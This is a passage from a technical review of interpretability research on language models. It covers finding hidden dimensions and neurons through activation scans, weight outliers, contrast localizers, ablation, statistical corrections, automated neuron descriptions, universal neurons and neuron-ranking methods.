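- Dimension 334 is highest at the starting marker and then at words that name the subject or topic, such as "biology", "Krebs" and "cellular".
- Dimension 1068 is high at function words such as "the", "is" and "to".
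- Dimension 2106 is high at biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation".
- Dimension 1046 ranks numbers and mathematical symbols highest.

They then sorted the 100 highest tokens for each dimension into classes. For dimension 2106, 73% were biological terms in the biology questions, but most were general words in the mathematics questions. This is fairly good evidence that the dimension carries some information about biology. The evidence that dimension 334 marks the subject is weaker. Its top tokens were 84% biological in biology questions and 53% mathematical in mathematics questions, but a dimension that was merely higher for content words than for function words would show a similar pattern. Comparing these shares with those for random dimensions would help to test this explanation.

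Describing dimension 1046 as active on numbers may be misleading. In one geometry question, its highest value was 0.4, at the digit 2, and the next highest were all negative. Because the method selected this dimension for its large average magnitude, it probably has strongly negative values at most tokens and values close to zero at numbers. Those near-zero values could still help the model recognise numbers.

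The paper also tests whether adjusting these dimensions improves the model's answers. For each subject, the researchers subtracted Gemma's average state on questions it got wrong from its average state on those it got right, then added the difference to its state while it answered new questions. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.51 points when they used all the dimensions and 3.09 points when they used only the top-ranked ones.

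But they report each method's best result over all settings, and the restricted method had an extra setting to adjust, the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions for every subject, the gain was 1.47 points, slightly below the gain from using all of them. With 500, more than a fifth of the total, it was 2.07 points. These results suggest that much of the useful adjustment is in the larger dimensions, but they don't point to just a handful.

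### Dimensions that stand out in the weights

The scans so far all run the model on text, but some hidden dimensions also stand out in the weights. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined the attention weights of 11 models. In each matrix, they measured the total size of the weights that connect to each hidden dimension. They flagged a dimension if this size was more than four standard deviations above the average, and called it persistent if they flagged it in at least three layers.

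In the matrices that write the heads' output to the stream, dimension 3840 of the first Llama 7B and dimension 1512 of Llama 2 7B passed the threshold in all 32 layers, and dimension 588 of RoBERTa, an older model, passed it in all 12. If the sizes followed a normal distribution and the layers were independent, each dimension would have about a 0.00003 probability of passing in any one layer, so chance can't explain why these dimensions passed in every layer.

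Two of the persistent dimensions have already appeared in studies of activations. Dimension 2533 of Llama 2 7B, one of the two that hold massive activations, stood out in the query matrices of all 32 layers. Dimension 4055 of Llama 3 8B stood out in the output matrices of 30 layers. Roh and colleagues found that the dimension with the same number in Llama 3.1 8B responds to words that name the subject, much like dimension 334 in Gemma. The overlap suggests that reading the weights could find candidates with even less compute, though two matches are not a systematic test.

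The results for query, key and value matrices are harder to interpret than those for output matrices. A learned scale multiplies each coordinate just before it enters those three matrices, so large weights may partly compensate for a small scale. Dewage and colleagues suggest that the persistent dimensions serve as channels for communication between layers, but their experiments don't test this, because they removed thousands of weights or components at once and never one persistent dimension on its own. Replacing dimension 1512 in Llama 2 7B with zero, and separately with its average, would directly test whether the model uses it to carry information.

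## Comparing every unit's activity between two kinds of input

Roh and colleagues needed about 6.6 million runs to remove every hidden dimension of a small model, one at a time. A scan that only reads the model's activity takes much less compute. The researcher records every hidden dimension at every layer on two sets of inputs, picks the units that respond most differently to the two sets, and removes only those. The method comes from brain imaging, where researchers call the pair of input sets a localizer.

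### From brain scans to hidden dimensions

Neuroscientists identify a person's language areas by what they respond to, not by their exact position. The person lies in a scanner and reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences count as the language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same reading material through language models:

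1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, one at a time.
2. After each layer, record the size of every hidden dimension at the last token. In Llama 3.1 8B this gives 131,072 units.
3. For each unit, compute a t-statistic that compares its average size on the two sets.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t, which is 1,310 units.
5. Set those units to zero and test the model's language ability, then do the same with random units.

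Let $\bar a_j^S$ and $\bar a_j^N$ be the average size of unit $j$ on the sentences and the non-words, $v_j^S$ and $v_j^N$ the variances, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ the numbers of inputs. Welch's version of the t-statistic, which allows the two variances to differ, is

$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j^S - \bar a_j^N}{\sqrt{v_j^S/n_S + v_j^N/n_N}}$$

The denominator estimates how much the difference would vary from one sample of inputs to another. If a unit averages 1.2 on the sentences and 1.0 on the non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on both, then $t$ is 0.2/0.073, or about 2.7.

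The method compares the magnitudes of activations and ignores their signs, so a unit that stays near 3 on sentences and near −3 on non-words has a $t$ close to zero even though it separates the two perfectly. Sentences and non-word lists also differ in more than meaning. Made-up words usually break into more tokens than ordinary ones, and AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input off at 12 tokens to keep the lengths equal. Many non-word lists therefore probably ended early, some in the middle of a word, and a unit that responds to word fragments could show a difference for that reason alone.

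### A "language network" in ten models

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. For comparison, they removed random sets of the same size, drawn three times from the units the localizer had not selected. The table gives the average score on three collections of language tests (SyntaxGym, BLiMP and GLUE) for four of the models, and then the average over all ten.

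| Model | Nothing removed | Top 0.125% | Top 1% | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 69.70 | 45.43 | 38.21 | 60.25 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 77.74 | 54.88 | 40.98 | 76.01 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.76 | 69.33 | 36.86 | 72.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.05 | 75.43 | 55.88 | 76.09 |
| Average of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing 46 units from Gemma 2B cut the score by 24 points. When Llama 3.1 8B had its top 1% of units removed, it continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but it still finished the sentence correctly when random units were removed instead.

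The selected units also behaved consistently on new material, responding most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words. Neuroscientists find the same order in the brain's language areas. The units responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. Small sets of these units predicted the brain activity of people reading the same text better than random units did, but at 1% of the units this advantage was no longer significant.

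People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still reason and do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike these people, the models could do neither without the selected units, because the models failed to understand any task put into words. This would happen if the selected units formed a language network that all text must pass through, but also if removing them damaged the model generally.

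### Whether outlier dimensions explain the damage

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the low scores could come from general damage to the model. They point out that a search for large differences in activity is likely to pick outlier dimensions, and that setting these to zero ruins a model regardless of what those dimensions do.

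Large values alone don't get a unit selected. Multiplying all of a unit's values by 1,000 would multiply the top and bottom of the t-statistic by 1,000, leaving $t$ unchanged. But a unit with large values can be selected for a relatively small change if those values are steady. Suppose an outlier averages 2,010 on sentences and 2,000 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 30. Its $t$ is about 3.7, higher than in the earlier example, although its value changes by only half a percent. Setting the unit to zero then changes it by about 2,000, which is 200 times the difference of 10 that the localizer detected.

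The random controls don't settle the question, because they exclude every unit that the localizer selected, including any outliers. The Gemma 2B results suggest that removing a few units can do great damage. Removing a random 0.5% of its units lowered its score by 0.8 points on average, but removing a random 1% lowered it by 9.5. This jump would make sense if one of the three random sets happened to contain a unit that is essential to the model. In the other nine models, removing a random 1% lowered the score by less than 3 points.

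Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) partly address this concern in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, which uses the same kind of localizer to study grammar. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localizer separately on two halves of the data. If the localizer selected outliers regardless of content, it would have selected the same ones in both runs. The two sets of selected units overlapped by 1.03%, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

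This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not an outlier that responds slightly to the contrast, like the one in the example. A second result from Kryvosheieva and colleagues is more useful for that case. When they replaced activations with averages instead of zero, which leaves a constant outlier nearly unchanged, ablating their selected units still did more damage than ablating random ones. But their contrast was much narrower than sentences against non-words, so the result may not carry over to the language network. A direct test would remove the known outlier dimensions from AlKhamissi and colleagues' list and repeat the ablation with averages.

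### Testing 131,072 units at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. With 131,072 units and no real difference in any of them, valid tests would therefore flag

$$131{,}072 \times 0.05 \approx 6{,}554$$

units on average. Brain-imaging researchers have a famous warning about this from 2009, when a team scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, the analysis found active spots in the fish.

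In a transformer, these false alarms can also repeat across consecutive layers. If hidden dimension 500 passes by chance in layer 10, it will often pass in layers 11 and 12 too, because its value carries over. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but a researcher could mistake the repetition for a stable signal.

Keeping the top 1% avoids choosing a threshold but doesn't test whether there is any effect. The rule returns 1,310 units from Llama 3.1 8B even if the two sets of inputs are interchangeable. In that case, the selected units would have an average $t$ of about 2.7 on the inputs used to choose them and about zero on new ones. A chart of their activity on the original inputs would misleadingly show a clear difference between the two sets.

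Researchers can correct for the number of tests. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by 131,072, so a unit passes only if its p-value is below about $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$. The fewer the inputs, the larger the difference a unit needs to pass. With 240 inputs of each kind, it needs a $t$ of about 5.2, or a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. With ten of each kind, it needs a $t$ of about 7.8, or 3.5 standard deviations, which few real units are likely to reach.

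Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The researcher sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{m}$$

Keeping the first $k$ units then limits the expected share of false alarms among them to 5%, if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues used this type of correction to measure how selective each layer was, but not to decide which units to remove.

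A correction only deals with chance. Sentences and non-words differ in so many ways that thousands of units could pass even the strictest test without doing anything specific to language. Other controls address different problems:

- **New inputs.** Choosing units on one half of the data and testing them on the other removes the exaggeration that selection causes. If both halves come from the same templates, units that respond to a quirk of the templates will still pass.
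- **Matched random units.** A random set is a fairer comparison if it comes from the same layers and its units have similar sizes and variances. The number of sets matters too. A selected set that does worse than three random ones would do so by luck one time in four, so a claim at the 1% level needs at least 99 random sets.
- **Shuffled labels.** Repeating the whole procedure with random labels shows how much agreement or selectivity it produces when there is nothing to find.
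- **Untrained models.** A network with random weights still gives different activations to different tokens, so a localizer may find units in it that pass every statistical test. This control shows how much of the selectivity comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. It is no help with ablation, because an untrained model has no ability to lose.

### Localizers for arithmetic and beliefs

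Chance matters more when the sets of inputs are small. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for abilities other than language. For demanding reasoning, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or written account.

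The results differed between models. Removing the top 1% of arithmetic units lowered Phi-3.5 Mini's score on a mathematics test from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units did not lower it. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing the arithmetic units lowered the score from 48.8% to 39.8%, and removing random units lowered it to 39.4%. Qwen2.5 3B also answered 81.8% of questions about false beliefs correctly, which fell to 77.1% after its theory-of-mind units were removed and to 46.9% after random units were removed.

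Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then ran a larger test on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared each unit's activity between the same two sets of ten stories, and between hard and easy arithmetic. They set the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1% of units (15 random sets per model) to zero and measured performance on three theory-of-mind tests and three mathematics tests.

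Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. Removing the arithmetic units also hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method may not identify units that matter for these tasks.

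The bottom units may be a less neutral control than they seem. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units with the lowest activation, but if they ranked units by the signed t-statistic, the bottom units are the ones that respond most strongly to the control inputs, such as the easy sums. A model might well need those units for mathematics. This would not explain why random units did as much damage as the top ones.

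The small number of stories is a more likely cause of the poor theory-of-mind results. If a unit's activity differs by half a standard deviation between two sets of $n$ inputs, its $t$-statistic averages about $0.5\sqrt{n/2}$, which is 5.5 with 240 inputs in each set but only 1.1 with ten. If no unit's activity truly differed between the sets, the top 1% would start at a $t$ of about 2.6 with ten inputs. A useful unit with a half-standard-deviation difference would therefore have roughly a one in ten chance of reaching the top 1%, and most of the units selected could be noise.

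In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 100 new items for each condition of four localizers, which cover false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral judgement. They also added a stricter rule for selecting units. Unlike the earlier studies, they report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. They attribute the earlier studies' failure to find such evidence to the very small set of stories. They call their evidence that models use the same units to interpret indirect language "suggestive".

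### Units for grammatical agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied the localizer to much finer distinctions and used several of the controls described above. Their sentences came from BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In each pair, one sentence is correct and the other breaks a rule. The researchers ran seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and kept the top 1% of units for each phenomenon.

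When they selected units separately on two halves of the pairs, the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, so the selection is far more stable than the L1 probes for false answers. Removing the units chosen on one half lowered the model's accuracy on the other half by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for removing random units.

That average combines very different results across models. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.72 in Mistral 7B, but it averaged 3.9 in the other five, including 0.76 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Phenomena with more stable units did not show larger drops. A unit can reliably distinguish correct from incorrect sentences without affecting which sentence the model prefers.

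The main finding is that tests of agreement, the rules that make one word match another in number or gender, share units. Different tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this boy", "these boys") shared 69% of their units on average. Tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40%, and tests of agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to shared 23%. The three types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Within other categories, such as quantifiers, the phenomena had almost no units in common, even though each had a stable list of units.

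The same pattern appeared in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. The overlap is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of the English test sentences.

In Gemma, one unit was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena, though no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67. The Gemma unit may respond to something broader than grammar, such as how surprising a sentence is. Gemma also had the largest drop after ablation, so it is worth checking how much of that drop comes from a few units like this one.

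### Neurons for four kinds of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It scored neurons instead of hidden dimensions, and it used attribution patching instead of a t-test, on matched pairs of prompts with different correct answers.

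For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two lists, measured by Jaccard similarity, averaged 12.9% for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Two lists of 1,311 neurons would then share about 300 neurons if the tasks were of the same kind and about 76 if they were not, while random lists would share one or two. Lists for tasks of the same kind therefore overlap substantially, but most of their neurons still differ.

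The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep. Overlap within a kind of input was 5.4 times the overlap between kinds for the top 0.05% of neurons, but 1.4 times for the top 5%. Some of that decline is a mathematical effect of keeping more neurons.

In the ablation tests, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and gave them the values they would have had on the other version of a different task's prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks were of the same kind and by 2.5 when they were not. These replacement values come from a prompt with a different correct answer, so they push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information. In Qwen2.5 32B, the researchers repeated the test with averages and zeros. The table gives the points of accuracy lost:

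| Neurons from | Same kind of task, swapped values | Same kind, averages | Same kind, zeros | Other kinds, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The losses are much smaller without the push towards a wrong answer. Swapping also cannot reveal that two kinds of task rely on the same neuron if its value is the same on both prompts, because the swap leaves it unchanged. Replacing the value with an average or zero can reveal this reliance. The losses on other kinds of task remained small with both replacements, so the specialisation is not just a product of the swapping method.

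Tasks of the same kind may also share neurons because their prompts look alike. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same layout, with two worked examples before the question. Han and colleagues found that similarity of meaning between prompts did not fully explain the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This supports their view that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 is also much smaller and may represent the content of the prompts less well.

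### Where the studies disagree

The largest conflict concerns language. AlKhamissi and colleagues set to zero the hidden dimensions that respond to sentences in general, and their models could then do nothing in words. Han and colleagues swapped the activations of neurons that distinguish, for example, a singular from a plural, which lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on all other kinds of task by less than 0.5. A model needs to read sentences to solve a word problem, but it may not need to get the verb ending right. The contrast is also to be expected if Hanna and colleagues' objection is right, since Han and colleagues avoided the hidden dimensions where outliers occur and did not replace activations with zero in their main test.

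Hanna and colleagues also searched for a language network but, unlike Han and colleagues, concluded that tasks about the form of language do not share a single network. In five models, they found circuits for five of these tasks, including subject-verb agreement, and for five tasks that required reasoning or knowledge. The median overlap was 0.15 between two language-form circuits and 0.11 between a language-form circuit and one of the others.

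On the same measure, Han and colleagues' language tasks overlapped less with one another (0.099), but they overlapped far less with other kinds of task (0.010). The difference between the studies is probably due to the units they counted. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP block as one part and counted the connections between blocks and attention heads. Two tasks that use separate neurons in the same block can therefore share a connection, whereas counting neurons would distinguish them. Hanna and colleagues did find a division when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Circuits for language-form tasks did better on other language-form tasks than on reasoning or knowledge tasks.

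Jamaa and colleagues found no units specific to theory of mind, Tsvilodub and colleagues report finding some, and Han and colleagues' evidence falls in between. Han and colleagues' social reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 on the remaining tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074, and 0.146 in the reverse comparison), unlike those for the other three kinds of neurons. Their social tasks had between 204 and 2,000 pairs of prompts each, so a shortage of stories can't be the only reason social reasoning is hard to localize.

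## Catalogues and maps of whole networks

A localizer can only find units that respond to a contrast a researcher thought of, such as sentences against non-words. A catalogue instead records something about every neuron in a model, such as a short description or how often the neuron is active, so researchers can look for patterns they had no hypothesis about. A map groups the units into regions and names each region.

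### Describing every neuron automatically

Nobody can read text examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. For each neuron, they did the following:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect the excerpts in which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description.
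3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some excerpts, and ask it to guess the activation at each token.
4. Score the description by how well the guesses $g_i$ match the real activations $s_i$, using the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Large activations dominate the correlation score, so a description of a neuron can score well while leaving out a weaker second role. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the activations guessed from the description are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the description doesn't account for the neuron's response to the last token.

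GPT-4 generated descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400). Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher. In 2024, the research lab Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, generated by smaller open models trained for the task. Researchers now use such descriptions mainly to look up neurons. For example, Arora and colleagues read them to pick out neurons with clear meanings from their Dallas circuit.

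The first step is harder in newer models because they use gated neurons, in which either of the two factors can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze found that the four combinations can have quite different meanings. They ran a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 20 million tokens and examined a neuron in the last layer whose output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ points towards the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other factor negative, so the neuron pushed the model away from predicting "again". This effect was strongest before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "later".

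In another 17.34% of cases both factors were negative, which makes the product positive. These activations were largest where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once". This is the neuron's clearest role, but a search for its strongest activations would miss it. The Swish function never falls below about −0.28, so activations with a negative gate are usually small and the other combinations rank above them. Gerstner and Schütze therefore collect the strongest examples separately for each combination.

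Even an accurate description of this kind covers only when a neuron is active, not what it does to the output. ADAG's mislabelled groups in the medical example show that a neuron's effect can be very different from what its description suggests.

### Neurons that never activate

Simple counts can reveal things that collections of examples would not. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron was active, in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. The researchers loaded one layer at a time, which let them run the main experiments on a single GPU.

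Many neurons were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of the more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, law and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were dead. The layers with a substantial share of dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and the live neurons there activated less often than those in other layers.

A dead neuron could still respond to something very rare. If a neuron is active on one token in 10 million, the chance that 20 million independent tokens miss it is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Tokens in real text come in related groups, so the true chance is higher. Voita and colleagues point out that such rare responses would still fit their suggested explanation, which is that early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, and these are few enough that some can have their own neurons in a large model.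 Later layers deal with far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to serve several.

Dead neurons also affect experiments that compare chosen neurons with random ones. In a layer where 70% of the neurons are dead, a random set contains mostly neurons whose removal can't change anything on ordinary text. Almost any set of active neurons would look important by comparison, which is another reason to match the random neurons to the chosen ones. In models with gated neurons, activations are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold before they can count dead neurons.

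In the same recordings, Voita and colleagues found neurons that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron as a detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 of them. Most detected variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The detectors in any single layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, and together they covered over 10,000.

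More than 80% of these neurons push the residual stream away from the token they detect. The neuron that detects "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers the score of "school". Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing the current word to make room for a prediction of the next one. They found this pattern because they looked at the tokens a neuron suppresses as well as those it promotes.

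Other neurons depend on a token's position more than on the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between position and activity. If $f_p$ is how often a neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is how often it is active overall, and there are $T$ positions, this is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

The mutual information between position and a neuron's activity is zero if position makes no difference. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons that each cover certain ranges of positions together cover all of them. The cutoff of 0.05 excludes some neurons whose activity is completely determined by position. For example, a neuron active at exactly the first 17 of 2,048 positions scores 0.048 with natural logarithms, so the search rejects it. Voita and colleagues started looking for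 positional neurons because they had found neurons active only at the first few positions.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If two models trained from different random starting points both develop a neuron for the same thing, that neuron is less likely to be an accident of training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted how often this happens. They ran five copies of GPT-2 medium, differing only in their random seed, on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so this required about 39 billion correlations.

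With so many candidates, every neuron will have a best match, so the size of the correlation needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the neurons of each layer at random and found the best match among the mixtures. If neurons had no special status as coordinates, the mixtures would do as well as the real neurons. They then subtracted this baseline and averaged over the four other models:

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_{j}\tilde\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

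where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron of model $m$ and $\tilde\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principle dictates this threshold.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, at 1.26%, but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. That is about 1,530 neurons, so GPT-2 small had more universal neurons than the larger GPT-2 medium.

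The count is a lower limit on how much the models have in common. Suppose one model has a single neuron for medical text and another has two, each active on half of the cases. The single neuron's correlation with either of the two is about $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. If the second model instead has four neurons, each active on a quarter of the cases, the correlation is about 0.5. After subtracting the baseline, the single neuron then no longer counts as universal, although both models recognise medical text.

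Universal neurons differ from other neurons in ways that are measurable in a single model. They have large weights and are usually inactive but occasionally very active, whereas the activity of other neurons, measured before the nonlinearity, is roughly normally distributed. Gurnee and colleagues found that most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical writing. One lowers the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

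A few groups stood out by their effect on other parts of the model. Many neurons in the later layers raise the scores of a set of related tokens, and others in still later layers lower the scores of such a set. Some neurons act through the final normalisation to change the model's confidence in its prediction without favouring particular words. Others make an attention head attend to the first token, which in effect switches the head off. A search for neurons involved in a particular topic would be unlikely to find any of these functions, because they aren't specific to a topic.

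*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the model's loss. That increase should be compared with the effect of ablating other neurons with equally large weights, because removing a neuron with large weights tends to do more damage whether or not it recurs in other models.

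These results are discouraging for anyone with a list of neurons from one model. Even between models with the same design and training data, which is the most favourable case, 95% or more of the neurons have no close counterpart.

### Which earlier units a neuron depends on

A catalogue can also record connections. Every neuron reads from a residual stream that contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so in principle it depends on all of them. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) tested how many of these inputs a neuron needs in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

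The stream is a sum, so a neuron's input before the nonlinearity is a sum too. An earlier unit with activation $c$ and output vector $u$ contributes $c\,(w \cdot u)/Z$, where $w$ is the neuron's input weights and $Z$ the normalisation. Only $c/Z$ changes from one token to another, so the variance of the contribution is

$$R = (w \cdot u)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c/Z)$$

An earlier unit scores highly if its activation varies a lot and its output weights align with the neuron's input weights. The variances take one pass over sample text to compute, and the dot products come from the weights, so scoring every pair of units requires no interventions.

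Knittel and Pfister then kept each neuron's highest-scoring inputs, fixed the others at their averages, and compared the result with the neuron's real input. With the top 5% of inputs, the approximation separated active from inactive tokens with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. With a random 25%, the AUROC was only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layer. In the first layer, the top 1% was almost enough, because the neurons there depend mostly on the token itself and its position. In later layers, neurons tended to rely most on the layers just before them.

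A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 43,008 inputs (11 × 3,072 earlier neurons and 12 × 768 attention coordinates), and 5% of them is still about 2,150. Fewer are active on any one token. Knittel and Pfister give the example of keeping 10% of the inputs when only 5% of the earlier neurons are active. In GPT-2 small, that would leave about 170 neurons. A person could examine 170 inputs for one neuron, but not for each of the model's 36,864 neurons.

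They also applied the restriction to every neuron in every layer at once, so that errors could build up. Moderate restriction barely changed perplexity. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron worked better than using a single list for the whole model until the share of inputs kept fell to between 10% and 5% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen.

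Knittel and Pfister attribute Qwen's result to its gated neurons, which have two sets of inputs to approximate instead of one. Patrawala and colleagues found cancellation between neighbouring layers in Qwen2 but not in GPT-2. This cancellation could also contribute, because keeping only one of two opposing inputs creates a large error.

The selection shows that certain inputs are enough, but not that they are necessary, because another subset might work as well. Knittel and Pfister say the true number of dependencies may be lower than they report. They also make an arbitrary choice for attention by treating each value coordinate within a head as a separate unit. As the rotation argument showed, those coordinates can be mixed without changing what the model computes, but mixing them would change how many a neuron appears to need. Counting whole heads would avoid this problem.

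### Ranking neurons by a lower bound

Building a catalogue often requires ranking neurons, for example by how much they contribute when the model writes code. The usual method averages each neuron's score over many examples, but a few extreme cases can give a neuron a high average. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks neurons by a cautious estimate of the average.

Their score for neuron $j$ on one token is the part of its output that points in the same direction as the output of its whole MLP block. In the notation used earlier,

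$$e_j = s_j\,\frac{v_j \cdot m}{\|m\|}$$

These scores add up to the length of the block's output. If that length is 10 and a neuron scores 2, the neuron supplied a fifth of it. A neuron with a negative score subtracted from the total.

Wang and colleagues collect the scores at every token the model generates in answer to, for example, 378 programming problems. They then use a Bayesian model to find a value that the neuron's true average exceeds with 95% probability. Given enough observations, this is close to

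$$\bar e_j - 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar e_j$ is the average over $n$ tokens and $\hat\sigma_j$ the standard deviation. With 100 tokens, a steady neuron with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 0.34. An erratic one with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 3 gets 0.11, so the steady neuron ranks higher.

The correction shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. With 100,000 tokens, the same two neurons get 0.49 and 0.58, and their order again matches that of the plain averages. Several hundred programming answers could easily contain that many tokens. The formula also treats tokens from the same answer as independent, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. A bound based on the number of answers would penalise erratic neurons more.

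Wang and colleagues tested the ranking by setting the chosen MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B to zero and measuring accuracy on two programming tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), two mathematics tests and a science test. The examples used for the ranking came from MBPP+. For the last row, they first excluded neurons that also ranked highly on ordinary encyclopedia text.

| Neurons set to zero | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA (science) |
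|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.28% | 83.54% | 94.40% | 87.31% | 45.45% |
| Top 5 per layer by plain average | 75.13% | 0.00% | 89.86% | 87.31% | 43.43% |
| Top 5 per layer by lower bound | 74.34% | 0.00% | 92.80% | 82.83% | 44.95% |
| Top 1% per layer by lower bound, filtered | 3.17% | 1.22% | 85.41% | 75.11% | 52.53% |

The two rankings gave nearly the same results. The paper's summary measure, which compares the damage to programming with the damage to everything else, was 2.91 for the lower bound and 2.79 for the plain average. That gap comes mostly from differences of a few points on the other tests.

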